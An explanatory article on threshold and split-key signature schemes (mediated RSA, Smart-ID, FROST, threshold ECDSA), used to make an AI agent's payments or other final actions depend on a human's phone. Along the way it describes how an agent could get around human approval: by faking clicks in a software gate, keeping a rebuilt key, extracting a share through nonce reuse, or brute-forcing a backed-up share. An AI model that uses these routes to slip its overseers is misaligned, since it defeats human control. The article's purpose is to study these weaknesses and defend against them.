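# Split keys that make an AI system's final action depend on a human's device

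## Keys, shares and the last step of an action

A split key is a cryptographic key that exists only in parts, held by different people or machines, so that no single holder can sign or decrypt with it. Cryptographers have developed the idea since the late 1970s, mainly to protect organizations against stolen keys and dishonest staff. The same technique can make an AI system depend on a person if the system's computer holds one part of the key and the person's phone or other device holds another. An action that needs the key then cannot be completed until the person has reviewed it and the device has done its part of the computation.

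A company might use an AI agent, an AI system that prepares and requests actions through software tools, to handle its supplier invoices. The agent matches an invoice to an order, looks up the supplier's account and prepares a payment of €40,000. Up to this point, the company can undo everything by deleting the draft payment. The bank moves the money only when it receives an instruction with a valid digital signature from the company. Producing that signature is the final action, the last step in making the payment happen.

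The bank in this example is the verifier, the party that checks the finished signature and acts on it. For other actions, the verifier might be a blockchain or a software updater. The finance manager's phone is the human device, which holds the manager's part of the key and which the manager uses to review and approve the request. The last step of some actions uses a secret instead of a signature, such as a password for logging in to a supplier's portal. A separate service called a custodian can then store the sealed password and use it for an approved operation, so that the agent never holds it.

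### Public and private keys

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are two mathematically linked numbers. In the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the signer generates the signature with a private key and others verify it with the matching public key. Everyone can know the public key, but the scheme is secure only as long as nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. In the payment example, the company gave the bank its public key when it set up the account, and the bank needs nothing else to check a signature.

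The signature depends on both the message and the key, so the check fails if someone changes €40,000 to €41,000 or swaps the account number after signing. A valid signature shows the bank only that some person or program with the use of the private key signed this exact instruction. It doesn't show whether the finance manager studied the invoice or even knew about the payment.

Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key in a key pair, but only the private key can decrypt it. A company could encrypt the password for a supplier's portal this way and leave the encrypted copy on the agent's computer, where it is useless until someone decrypts it with the private key.

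In practice, anyone who has the private key can take the action. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts private keys with the credentials that programs normally use to call web services. Those credentials usually cover a limited set of operations, and the issuer can revoke them. A private key on a blockchain gives whoever has it control of the assets, and the network offers no way to reverse a completed transfer. The company in the example is slightly better off because a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but the company would have to notice the problem first.

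### A software gate and a split key

Most companies that let agents act already ask a person before risky steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 use runtime approval. In these systems, the software pauses, shows the user the proposed action, and waits for a yes or no.

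For the payment, such a gate might be a program on the company's server that holds the whole signing key. Its code contains a rule that any payment above €10,000 needs a click from the finance manager. The program can sign without the click at any time, and only that rule prevents it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) points out that the approval is a signal from code on the same machine, so an agent that can run commands there could start a second process in advance to supply the approval, or edit the file that configures the gate. The paper acknowledges that sandboxes and restricted permissions often prevent this. The gate is then only as secure as those restrictions, which are on the same machine where the agent works.

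Moving the key into hardware that signs on request and never releases the key prevents theft, but it does much less to prevent misuse. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) explains that once the agent has an open signing session, the hardware cannot distinguish a request the operator intended from one an attacker planted in a document the agent read. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a component with real authority that acts for the wrong party. Sambrook and Sovio put layers of checks in front of the hardware, and in their tests successful attacks through planted instructions fell from 18.1% of 144 trials to none. But when the operator has not fixed the document in advance, their guarantee depends on asking a human, and software outside the hardware does the asking. The whole key also remains in one place, where a program can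 request its use.

A split key is divided into shares, and one share alone can neither sign nor decrypt. The agent's server holds one share of the signing key and the manager's phone holds the other. Even if the agent rewrites every program on the server, switches off the approval prompt and forges the manager's click, it cannot produce a signature that the bank accepts, because it doesn't have the share on the phone.

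*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines such a scheme as a joint computation that does the work of an ordinary cryptographic algorithm "without combining the private/secret key in any single place". The call invites cryptographers to submit designs for public analysis, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks on them for September and October 2026. It requires the output to be interchangeable with that of the ordinary algorithm. In the payment example, the bank can therefore check a jointly made signature with the same software and the same kind of public key as any other, and the company can split its key without asking the bank to change anything. But because the signature looks ordinary, it carries no record of who took part in making it.

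*Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank employee who signs off on high-value transactions and goes rogue. If the key is split, the employee needs an accomplice. An AI agent in the same position would also need one, either the finance manager or whoever controls the manager's phone.

A split key ties a payment to a person only if the phone's contribution waits for that person's approval, and not for a message that the AI agent could send. This condition is easy to miss in practice. Ethereum IPTF, a group that publishes design patterns for institutions on the Ethereum blockchain, describes a custody system in which several signing machines each hold one share and no machine ever has the whole key. A separate program, the policy engine, checks every request against spending limits and required approvals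 before passing it to the signing machines. The group acknowledges that a compromised policy engine can release signatures that break the rules, so money can leave even though the key was never in one piece. If the signing machines contribute whenever a program tells them to, the company is again relying on a software check.

### Dividing a number

A private key is a large number, and the simplest way to divide a number is to write it as a sum. Suppose the secret is 13 and we count modulo 20, so after 19 the numbers start again at 0, like hours on a clock. The agent's server gets a random number from 0 to 19, say 17. The phone gets the difference, 13 − 17 = −4, which is 16 modulo 20. Adding the two shares recovers the secret, since 17 + 16 = 33 and 33 − 20 = 13.

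Someone who sees only the 17 learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the phone would hold 3; if it were 1, the phone would hold 4; and so on through all twenty possibilities, each as likely as before. Someone who sees only the phone's 16 also learns nothing. The same argument holds for real keys, which come from ranges with dozens of digits. For keys stored as strings of bits, the exclusive-or operation replaces addition.

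Additive sharing extends to any number of holders, but it needs all of their shares, so if the phone is lost, the key is lost too. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solves this with a threshold scheme, which divides a secret into *n* shares so that any *t* of them recover it and fewer than *t* reveal nothing about it. This is usually written *t*-of-*n*. The paper starts from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

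The 2-of-3 case needs only a straight line. Work modulo 11 this time, and let the secret be 6. Draw a line that has height 6 at position 0 and a random slope, say 4, so that its height at position *x* is 6 + 4*x*. The shares are points on that line:

| Holder | Position | Height | Share (modulo 11) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's server | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Manager's phone | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Backup in a safe | 3 | 18 | 7 |

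Two points determine a line. The phone and the safe hold the values 3 and 7, which give a slope of 4. Two steps back from the phone's position, the line's value is 3 − 8 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, and this is the secret. The server and the phone hold 10 and 3, a drop of 7, which equals a rise of 4 modulo 11, so one step back from the server's position also gives 6. The server's single point lies on exactly one line for each of the eleven possible secrets, so it does not narrow them down. The modulus must be prime because finding the slope can require division, which does not always work modulo a composite number such as 20. A threshold of three uses a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds use polynomials of higher degree.

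The table also shows why the choice of threshold affects security as well as convenience. The server and the safe hold two shares between them, so an agent that obtained the backup share from the safe would not need the phone.

### Shares and partial results

Both methods divide a key and put it back together, and theRebuilding step is the problem. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) note in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* that secret sharing protects a key while it is stored, but a conventional signing algorithm needs the whole key as input, so someone has to rebuild it for each signature.

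In Shamir's own example, a company signs its checks digitally, and each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key. To sign a check, three executives insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the key, signs the check, and later destroys its temporary copy of the key. The arrangement is secure as long as the machine destroys that copy. Suppose the agent's server replaces the machine, with one share on the server and the other on the manager's phone. On Monday the manager reviews and approves the €40,000 payment, and the phone sends its share. The server adds the two shares, signs the payment, and keeps the key. On Tuesday it can sign a €90,000 payment to anyone without the phone. Even on Monday, it could have signed a different payment from the one the manager approved.

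In *Threshold cryptosystems*, Desmedt and Frankel (1990) described the same danger for groups of employees. They noted that whoever receives all the shares "may keep the key", and that a public key other people already rely on is hard to replace. The company in the example would have to create a new key pair and register it with the bank. Handing out new shares of the old key would not help, because the server already has the whole key.

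Their solution was to let each holder keep the share and send only a partial result, which the holder computes from the share for one particular message. They built it on ElGamal encryption. Every ElGamal ciphertext comes with a starting number that the sender made from fresh random input. The recipient raises this number to the power of the private key to get the factor that unlocks that one message. Powers suit additive shares because multiplying a number's 17th power by its 16th power gives its 33rd power.

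The earlier split of 13 into 17 and 16 illustrates this. If the starting number is 2 and we calculate modulo 41, the powers of 2 repeat every twenty steps, so the exponent 33 (17 + 16) gives the same result as 13.

- With the whole key, 2 to the power 13 is 8,192, which leaves 33 modulo 41.
- The agent's server computes 2 to the power 17 and gets 36.
- The phone computes 2 to the power 16, gets 18, and sends the 18.
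- The server multiplies 36 by 18, which is 648, and that leaves 33 modulo 41.

The server now has the factor for this message, and the phone still has its 16. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 16 by trying all twenty possibilities. With full-size numbers, working back from the answer to the exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, and the scheme relies on the assumption that nobody can feasibly solve it. A partial result therefore hides the share only behind a hard calculation, while a share on its own reveals nothing, however much computing power an attacker has. Each new ciphertext has a new starting number, so the server needs the phone again. Signatures can be split in the same way, most simply in RSA, where two parties can each compute half of a signature from their own share of the exponent.

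A partial result is safe to send because it is computed from both the share and the message, and the share cannot be recovered from it. Not every value a device computes from its share is a partial result. In Desmedt and Frankel's threshold version, each participant first converts the share into a form that fits the particular group taking part, then applies it to the ciphertext. They warn that giving away the converted share is as bad as giving away the original.

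The phrase "releasing the share after review", which sometimes appears in descriptions of human approval for agents, is ambiguous. If the phone sends a partial result that it computed for the payment on its screen, the manager has approved only that payment. Sending the share itself would also approve every future payment.

Sending the share itself does little harm when the key works for only one action. A key made to open one sealed file has nothing left to protect once the file is open. Signing keys rarely fit this exception. Even if a bank accepts a key for only one payment, a server with the whole key can still choose which payment to make, unless the bank fixed the amount and payee beforehand.

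## Splitting a signing key between an AI system and a human's device

RSA is the easiest signature scheme to split because its private key is an exponent, which can be divided like the ElGamal exponent described earlier. The agent's server and the manager's phone each raise the message to the power of their own share, and the product of the two results is the company's signature. Schnorr signatures are almost as easy to split, but each one needs its own secret random number, and a mistake with that number can reveal the phone's share.

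### Mediated RSA

*A Method for Fast Revocation of Public Key Certificates and Security Capabilities* (Boneh, Ding and colleagues, 2001) describes a way to take away an employee's signing rights immediately. When a company dismisses an employee, Alice, it normally publishes a notice that her public key is no longer valid, and everyone who receives a signature from her has to check for the notice. In the paper's system, mediated RSA, Alice has only half of her private key. An online server, the mediator, holds the other half and helps with each signature. When Alice leaves, an administrator tells the mediator to stop helping, and she can no longer sign.

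An RSA public key consists of a modulus *n* and a public exponent *e*. The modulus is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. The private exponent *d* is chosen so that *e* · *d* = 1 modulo φ(*n*), where φ(*n*) = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). The signer turns the document into a number *m* and computes the signature *m*^*d* mod *n*. The verifier raises the signature to the power *e* modulo *n* and accepts it if the result is *m*.

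Additive sharing divides the private exponent into *d*₁ and *d*₂:

*d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ mod φ(*n*), so *m*^*d*₁ · *m*^*d*₂ = *m*^*d* mod *n*

With the primes 3 and 11, *n* is 33 and φ(*n*) is 20. If *e* is 3, then *d* is 7, because 3 · 7 = 21. The agent's server gets 12 and the phone gets 15, which add up to 27, or 7 modulo 20. The number 2 represents the payment.

- The server computes 2 to the power 12, which is 4,096 and leaves 4 modulo 33.
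- The phone computes 2 to the power 15, which is 32,768 and leaves 32.
- The server multiplies 4 by 32 to get 128, which leaves 29. This is the signature.
- The bank computes 29³, which is 24,389 and leaves 2, so it accepts.

In *The Security of Practical Two-Party RSA Signature Schemes*, Bellare and Sandhu proved that a class of simple protocols like this one is secure under assumptions about RSA itself.

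Neither the server nor the phone may hold φ(*n*), because anyone who has it can compute *d* from the public *e*, so neither can do the splitting. In mediated RSA, a certificate authority, the office that vouches for employees' public keys, generates each key and hands out the halves. Boneh and colleagues noted that a company might like the authority to keep a copy of each key so that the company could still read a dismissed employee's encrypted files. With an AI agent, any program that obtained such a copy could sign without the phone.

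The mediator in the original system looks Alice up in a list of revoked users and, if she isn't there, computes its half of the signature without anyone's approval. Putting the manager's phone in the mediator's place means replacing this lookup with a review, but the mathematics stays the same.

A thief who steals only the mediator's half cannot sign anything, but could give it to a revoked user. In *Fine-Grained Control of Security Capabilities*, a 2004 version of the work, Boneh, Ding and Tsudik pointed out that the authority can respond by splitting the same *d* into two new halves, without replacing the public key. New halves don't help if Alice already has the mediator's old half, so a company with an AI agent in her position should register a new key with the bank if it suspects a leak from the phone.

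Splitting makes RSA slower, though not by enough to matter for payments. In the 2004 tests, a signature with a 2,048-bit key took 178 milliseconds on a 930 MHz computer, compared with 43 milliseconds for ordinary RSA. Most of the difference arose because ordinary signers use the primes *p* and *q* to compute signatures faster, and neither holder of a split key knows them.

### Why the phone needs the whole message

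In the 2001 protocol, Alice sent the mediator only a hash of her message. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from a document of any length. The 2004 protocol sends the whole message, for a reason that matters to anyone using a phone as the mediator.

Forgers can exploit the fact that in RSA, the signature on a product is the product of the signatures. Suppose the numbers 2 and 5 stand for two small payments, and the manager approves both. The phone raises each number to the power 15 modulo 33, so it sends 32 for the first payment and 23 for the second. The agent's server multiplies these to get 736, which is 10 modulo 33. The phone would have sent the same number for the payment represented by 10, which the manager never saw. The server computes its own half for 10, which is 1, and combines the two halves into a valid signature for that payment.

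Real RSA signatures prevent this with hashing and padding. The signer hashes the document and extends the hash to the full length of the modulus in a fixed pattern, so an attacker can't easily find documents whose numbers multiply in a useful way. The protection depends on who does the hashing, because if the agent's server does it and sends the phone a finished number, the phone can't check whether that number came from a document.

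Boneh and colleagues could not prove the hash-only version secure under the usual assumptions. The mediator would compute its half of the signature for any number it received, so a user could collect enough answers to produce new signatures after being cut off. They cited an attack that Desmedt and Odlyzko published in 1985, which applies the multiplication trick on a large scale. They also thought that sending only the padded hash "might be fine" with one older padding method, though nobody has fully proved that method secure either. A phone needs the full payment, because the manager has to read it before approving it and can't do so from the hash.

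Some padding methods add random bits, and both parties must then use the same ones. If the agent's server could choose them, it would regain some control over the number that the phone signs. In the 2004 paper, the two parties generate the bits together with a coin-flipping protocol in which neither can bias the outcome. Padding without random bits doesn't need this step.

### Smart-ID and SplitKey

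Smart-ID, a service for logging in to websites and signing documents with a phone, has been available since 2016. It shows that a split RSA key can work for millions of ordinary users. Laud, Pankova and colleagues (2026) report in *SplitKey* that the service has 3.7 million active users in the three Baltic states, which have a total population of 6.1 million. They work mainly at Cybernetica, the Estonian company that developed the underlying SplitKey technology. Under EU law, a Smart-ID signature is equivalent to a handwritten one.

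The phone holds one part of the key and a server holds the other, and no authority ever has the whole key. *Server-Supported RSA Signatures for Mobile Devices* (Buldas, Kalu and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the scheme, explained why neither side should generate both parts. If the phone generated them, malware present at that moment could copy the complete key, and so could dishonest staff if the server generated them.

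The phone and the server each generate a complete RSA key, with the same public exponent. The user's public modulus is the product of the two moduli. A signature is valid modulo this product only if it is valid modulo each of the two, so signing requires both keys. The two signatures can be merged into one number using the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result about division with remainders.

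The phone's key needs more protection, because phones are easy to lose and their storage often ends up in cloud backups. Encrypting the key with a four-digit PIN would normally add almost no protection, because a thief with a copy could try all 10,000 PINs and see which one gives a working key. During SplitKey's setup, the phone computes a number from the PIN and a stored random string, subtracts that number from its private exponent, and sends the difference to the server. It then erases the exponent and the number. Every PIN produces a plausible number, and nothing left on the phone shows which one is right.

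The earlier toy key can illustrate this. Let the phone's own key have modulus 33 and private exponent 7. The PIN produces 12, and the server stores the remaining 15. The server also has a key of its own, with modulus 85 and private exponent 43. To sign the number 2:

1. The user enters the PIN. The phone recomputes 12, raises 2 to that power, and sends the result, 4.
2. The server raises 2 to the power 15, gets 32, and multiplies it by 4, which gives 29 modulo 33. It cubes 29 and gets 2, so the PIN was correct.
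3. The server signs with its own key. 2 to the power 43 leaves 8 modulo 85.
4. The server merges 29 and 8 into 1,283, the only number below 33 · 85 = 2,805 that leaves 29 when divided by 33 and 8 when divided by 85.

Anyone can check the result by cubing 1,283 modulo 2,805, which gives 2. If the user had entered a wrong PIN that produced 11 instead of 12, the server would have ended step 2 with 31, whose cube modulo 33 is 25 instead of 2. The server would have counted a wrong guess and refused to continue. It blocks the key after a set number of wrong guesses in a row. A thief with a copy of the phone's storage can therefore test PINs only through the server.

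A thief who copies the phone's data and also learns the PIN could sign as the user, but clone detection limits how long this can last. The phone and the server share a random string, which the phone sends with each request and which changes after every signature. If the phone's data has been copied, whichever device signs first receives the new string. When the other device sends the old one, the server detects the copy and blocks the key. The thief can still sign until the real user's next request. Buldas and colleagues suggested having the phone send dummy requests at regular intervals to shorten this period.

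Sarr (2019), in *Cryptanalysis and Improvement of Smart-ID's Clone Detection Mechanism*, found a flaw in the original version. With the right timing, a thief holding a copied share could guess PINs through the server and probably go unnoticed if every guess was wrong. The phone chose the new string in that version, so the thief could set it back to the old value after guessing. The service's operator, SK ID Solutions, responded in *IACR published Smart-ID's cryptanalysis* (2019) that the attacker was hypothetical and the attack depended on specific conditions. Snetkov, Vakarjuk and Laud, in *Universally Composable Server-Supported Signatures for Smartphones*, report that the deployed service has since dealt with the attack. The server chooses the string in their improved protocol, which they prove stays secure when many signing sessions run at the same time.

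Signing with a split key is fast enough to be practical, since it takes much less time than a manager needs to read an invoice. Laud and colleagues report 17 seconds to generate a key, which happens once, and 30 milliseconds to sign, without network delay. Buldas and colleagues estimated that the network could add between 100 milliseconds and a second.

### What changes when the agent starts the request

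In Smart-ID, the person's phone starts the request and a server responds automatically. For the supplier payment, the agent's server starts the request and the person's phone responds. The server and phone can still generate their keys separately and combine their signatures in the same way, but reversing the roles puts several of Smart-ID's protections on the wrong side.

Smart-ID's server checks who is asking for a signature, and it receives only the hashed and padded message, not the content the user is signing. The manager's phone, by contrast, has to check what the agent is asking for, so it needs the whole payment order and must show it to the manager and hash it itself. Buldas and colleagues warn that malware on a phone can swap the hash before the phone signs it. This danger remains when the phone does the checking, because an attacker who controls the phone could show the manager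 one payment and sign another.

The PIN check fails more seriously. It works in Smart-ID because the party that counts wrong guesses is independent of the thief. In the payment example, that party is the agent's server, which the phone is supposed to restrain. Snetkov and colleagues note that anyone who has both the server's share and the phone's PIN-protected memory can try every PIN and recognize the right one. An agent that found a backup of the phone's storage could do this in moments, without sending the phone any requests. The phone's share therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on the agent's server, such as a chip that counts wrong guesses itself or a third machine that the agent cannot control.

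The agent's server has no reason to report a copy of the phone's share, since a copy would let the agent avoid the manager's review. But the phone can keep the random string and use it to detect copies of the agent's share. If an attacker copied that share to another computer and sent requests from there, the strings would stop matching, and the phone could refuse to sign until someone had investigated.

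The phone should also accept requests only from the agent's server. In mediated RSA, the mediator's half of a signature is useless to a stranger, so Boneh and colleagues needed authentication only to stop people from slowing the mediator down with a flood of requests. When a manager approves requests on a phone, there is the further risk that someone who gets hundreds of them may start approving them without reading.

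Finally, one machine has to combine the two halves of the signature. If the agent's server does it, the server ends up with a signed payment that it can send to the bank at any time, or not at all. The manager might approve a payment on Monday, cancel the order on Tuesday and find on Friday that the money has gone. An expiry date inside the signed payment would limit this risk if the bank enforces it. Alternatively, the server can send its half to the phone, which can complete the signature and deliver it directly to the bank.

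### Schnorr signatures

RSA works well when reviewers are slow to respond. The phone computes its part of the signature from only its key share and the message, so it has nothing to prepare or remember while it waits for the manager. Schnorr signatures, the family that includes the widely used Ed25519 scheme, are shorter and faster to produce, but each one needs a fresh secret number.

The scheme starts from a public number *g* whose powers repeat after a prime number of steps. The private key is an exponent *x*, and the public key is *g*^*x*. To sign a message, the signer picks a random secret number *k*, known as a nonce, and computes *R* = *g*^*k*. Hashing *R*, the public key and the message together gives a number *c*, the challenge. The second part of the signature is

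*s* = *k* + *c* · *x*

and the complete signature is the pair (*R*, *s*). The verifier recomputes *c* and checks that *g*^*s* equals *R* times the public key to the power *c*. Modern systems use points on an elliptic curve in place of powers, but the algebra is the same.

The formula for *s* contains only a sum and a multiplication by a public number, so it splits into two similar sums. If *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂, then

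*s* = (*k*₁ + *c* · *x*₁) + (*k*₂ + *c* · *x*₂)

The server computes the first bracket and the phone computes the second. Each keeps its nonce secret and sends only *g* raised to that nonce. The product of these two powers is *R*.

This example uses *g* = 2 and arithmetic modulo 23. The powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so exponents are calculated modulo 11. The private key is 6, split into 9 for the server and 8 for the phone. The public key is 2^6 = 64, which is 18 modulo 23.

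| | Agent's server | Manager's phone | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the key (modulo 11) | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Nonce (modulo 11) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Power of 2 that each sends (modulo 23) | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Answer when the challenge is 3 (modulo 11) | 4 + 3 · 9 = 9 | 5 + 3 · 8 = 7 | 5 |

The signature is the pair (6, 5). The bank computes 2⁵ and 6 × 18³. Both leave a remainder of 9, so the signature is valid.

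### Why the nonce must be fresh

The phone's answer, 7, doesn't reveal the phone's share because the server doesn't know the nonce, 5, and so has one equation with two unknowns. If the phone ever uses the same nonce with a different challenge, the server gets a second equation and can solve for both the share and the nonce.

Suppose the phone reuses the nonce 5 and the challenge is now 8. Its answer is 5 + 8 · 8 = 69, which is 3 modulo 11. The server subtracts the first answer from the second, which cancels the nonce and leaves 3 − 7 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. This must equal the difference between the challenges, 5, times the phone's share. Only 8 fits, because 5 · 8 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11. The server now has the whole key and can sign without the manager.

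Ordinary Ed25519 signers avoid repeated nonces by computing the nonce from the key and the message, so a new message always gets a new nonce. With two signers, this method is unsafe. The manager might approve the €40,000 payment, see a connection error, and approve the same payment again. A phone that computed its nonce from the message would use the same one both times. The server can change its own nonce, which also changes the challenge, so two approvals of one genuine payment would be enough to reveal the phone's share.

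The phone therefore has to generate a new random nonce for every attempt, even when the message is the same, and erase it after use. Restoring a backup could also make the phone use a nonce twice, if the backup was made after the nonce was generated but before the phone signed with it.

### FROST

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a version for any threshold. The Internet Research Task Force published it as RFC 9591, a research group's specification and not an official internet standard.

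FROST uses Shamir shares like those in the earlier 2-of-3 example. The secret there was 6, the server held 10, the phone held 3, and the backup in the safe was 7. Before signing, each participant multiplies its share by a number that depends on who is taking part. When the server and the phone sign together, the server multiplies by 2 and gets 20, which is 9 modulo 11. The phone multiplies by −1 and gets −3, which is 8 modulo 11. These are the two shares in the Schnorr table. Signing with the server and the backup would use different multipliers, but the multiplied shares would add up to the same private key modulo 11.

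FROST also closes a gap in the simple two-party protocol. An agent could open many requests at once and wait to see the phone's power of *g* in each before choosing its own. By choosing carefully, it could arrange for the phone's answers to several approved payments to add up to a valid signature on another payment. FROST prevents this by giving each participant two nonces, *a* and *b*, and combining them with a number ρ that comes from hashing the public key, the message and everybody's published values. The phone's answer is then

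*a* + ρ · *b* + λ · *c* · *x*₂

where *x*₂ is now the phone's Shamir share and λ is its multiplier, −1 in the example. If the agent changes the message or its own published values, ρ changes unpredictably, and so does the phone's effective nonce. Answers from different requests no longer add up to anything useful.

Signing takes two rounds, and the manager's review belongs in the second:

1. The agent's server asks for a new signature. The phone generates its two nonces, stores them, and sends the matching public values. It can do this automatically, because it has not yet received a message and these values don't commit it to signing one.
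2. The server sends the complete payment order and the list of all published values. The phone checks that its own values are on the list and shows the payment to the manager. If the manager approves, the phone computes its answer, erases the nonces, and sends the answer to the server.

The server adds the answers to get the signature. In the specification, the program that passes messages and adds the answers is called the coordinator, and the agent's server can be the coordinator while also holding a share. The security claim covers a dishonest coordinator working with any number of dishonest signers below the threshold. A compromised agent could prevent the company from getting a signature by sending the phone nonsense or not responding, but it could not produce a signature without the phone.

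The phone needs the full message to compute the challenge *c* itself. If it accepted a challenge from the server, it would be helping to sign a message it had never received. Connolly and colleagues permit hashing very long messages first, as long as the hash function is strong enough that nobody can find two messages with the same hash. The agent could then send only the hash without weakening the cryptography, whereas doing so in mediated RSA weakens the security proof. But the manager could not tell from the hash alone what was being signed. For a large software release, the phone would have to obtain the file and compute the hash itself, or the manager would have to trust another machine to do so.

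The specification leaves checking the content to each application but recommends that signers validate what they sign so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages".

### What the verifier receives

The bank in the RSA example received the signature 29. A signer with the whole key would have computed the same number, since 2 to the power 7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by the modulus. The shares 12 and 15 do not appear in the signature, and splitting the key into 1 and 6 would have produced the same result. Schnorr signatures differ each time because of the nonces, but the bank checks them using only *R*, *s*, the message and one public key.

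Boneh and colleagues relied on this to add revocation to software that had none. Old web browsers and the Windows tool for checking signed programs could verify a signature but couldn't check whether the signer's key was still valid. A mediator made that check unnecessary, because a revoked signer could no longer produce a signature. Similarly, FROST can produce signatures that ordinary Ed25519 software accepts, and standard RSA software can check a Smart-ID signature. One practical limit is length, since SplitKey multiplies two 3,072-bit moduli to give a 6,144-bit signature, and the verifier's software must accept keys of that size.

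The signature doesn't show who took part in signing, so the bank also can't tell from it whether a complete copy of the key exists. If the company generated the key on one machine, split it and forgot to erase the original, an agent that found the original could sign without the phone. A bank that wants to rely on the manager's review would need separate evidence of how the company created the key.

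The company also has to split whichever signature scheme the verifier accepts. Many blockchains accept only ECDSA, and systems preparing for quantum computers are moving to ML-DSA. In both schemes, the two parts can't simply be added or multiplied to make a signature.

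## Two harder cases: ECDSA and post-quantum signatures

ECDSA is the most common signature scheme on blockchains. *Improving threshold ECDSA and its applications to AI Agents* (Reis and Santos, 2025) reports that 74 of the top 100 cryptocurrencies use it. ML-DSA is the US standard for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers can split the keys for both, but the agent's server and the manager's phone have to do much more of the computation jointly.

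### Why ECDSA parts don't add up

An ECDSA signer has a private key *x* and picks a fresh secret nonce *k* for each signature, as in Schnorr. The signer computes *R* = *g*^*k* and derives a public number *r* from it. If *h* is the hash of the message, the second part of the signature is

*s* = *k*⁻¹ · (*h* + *r* · *x*)

Here *k*⁻¹ is the inverse of *k*, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k*. The Schnorr formula only multiplies one secret by a public number and adds the other secret, whereas ECDSA inverts one secret and multiplies the result by the other.

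The numbers from the Schnorr example show the problem. The nonce was 9 modulo 11, split into 4 for the server and 5 for the phone. The inverse of 9 is 5, because 9 · 5 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The server can invert its 4 to get 3 and the phone can invert its 5 to get 9, but these add up to 12, which is 1 modulo 11 instead of the required 5.

Multiplication causes trouble too. Suppose the server and the phone somehow had shares *u*₁ and *u*₂ of the inverse, as well as their shares of the key. The product they need is

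(*u*₁ + *u*₂) · (*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *u*₁*x*₁ + *u*₁*x*₂ + *u*₂*x*₁ + *u*₂*x*₂

The server can compute *u*₁*x*₁ and the phone can compute *u*₂*x*₂. The other two terms each combine a secret from the server with a secret from the phone.

The inversion is the easier problem to avoid. Since the nonce is random, its inverse *u* is random as well, so the two parties can pick random shares of *u* and never compute *k*. They still need *R*, which is now *g* to the power 1/*u*. Reis and Santos describe the usual method, in which the parties also pick shares of a random mask γ, jointly compute δ = *u* · γ, and reveal δ. This leaks no information about *u* as long as γ stays secret. Each party publishes *g* raised to its share of γ. Multiplying these two powers gives *g*^γ, and raising that to the power 1/δ gives *R*.

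This example uses the same key as before. It replaces the elliptic curve with powers of 2 modulo 23, so *r* is simply *R*.

| | Agent's server | Manager's phone | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the key *x* (modulo 11) | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Share of *u* (modulo 11) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Share of the mask γ (modulo 11) | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Power of 2 that each publishes (modulo 23) | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Share of the product *u* · *x* (modulo 11) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
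| Share of *s* when *h* is 3 (modulo 11) | 9 | 10 | 8 |

The revealed δ is 5 · 4 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11, and its inverse is 5. Raising 16 to the power 5 gives 6 modulo 23, so *r* is 6. Each party then multiplies its share of *u* by *h*, multiplies its share of *u* · *x* by *r*, and adds the two results. The parties' sums add up to 8 modulo 11, which is what a signer with the whole key would get from 5 · (3 + 6 · 6).

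Everything in the table is simple arithmetic except the shares of *u* · *x*. To compute those shares and δ, the server and the phone have to multiply numbers that they can't show each other.

### Multiplying hidden numbers

One of the mixed terms in the example is the server's 2 times the phone's 8. The server and the phone each need a random-looking number, and the two numbers must add up to 16. Cryptographers have two main ways to do this.

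One family of protocols uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The server encrypts its 2 with its own key and sends the ciphertext. The phone can't read it, but it can multiply the number inside by 8 and add a random 4. The server decrypts the result, 20, which is 9 modulo 11. The phone keeps −4, which is 7 modulo 11, and 9 + 7 = 16. In a real protocol the phone's random number is far larger than the product, so the server learns nothing about the 8 from the decrypted result.

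The other family uses oblivious transfer, in which one party offers two messages and the other receives one. The sender doesn't learn which one was received, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. The server writes its 2 in binary, as 10. For the last digit, the phone offers 1 and 1 + 8. For the first digit, which is worth twice as much, it offers 3 and 3 + 16. The server takes the smaller number where its digit is 0 and the larger one where its digit is 1, so it gets 1 and 19. These add up to 20, or 9 modulo 11, and the phone again keeps −4, or 7. A full-size key has 256 binary digits, so this method needs hundreds of transfers, but each takes little computation.

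Homomorphic encryption requires sending less data but computing with much bigger numbers. In the laptop measurements that Reis and Santos cite, the slowest operation in Paillier encryption, a common homomorphic scheme, took about 14 milliseconds, roughly 500 times as long as an elliptic-curve operation. They estimate that for three signers, such operations add up to 1.33 seconds per signature in a 2024 protocol. Nearly all of this work can be done before the message is known. The phone could do its part in the background, with only a quick last step after the manager approves, as long as it never reuses a preparation.

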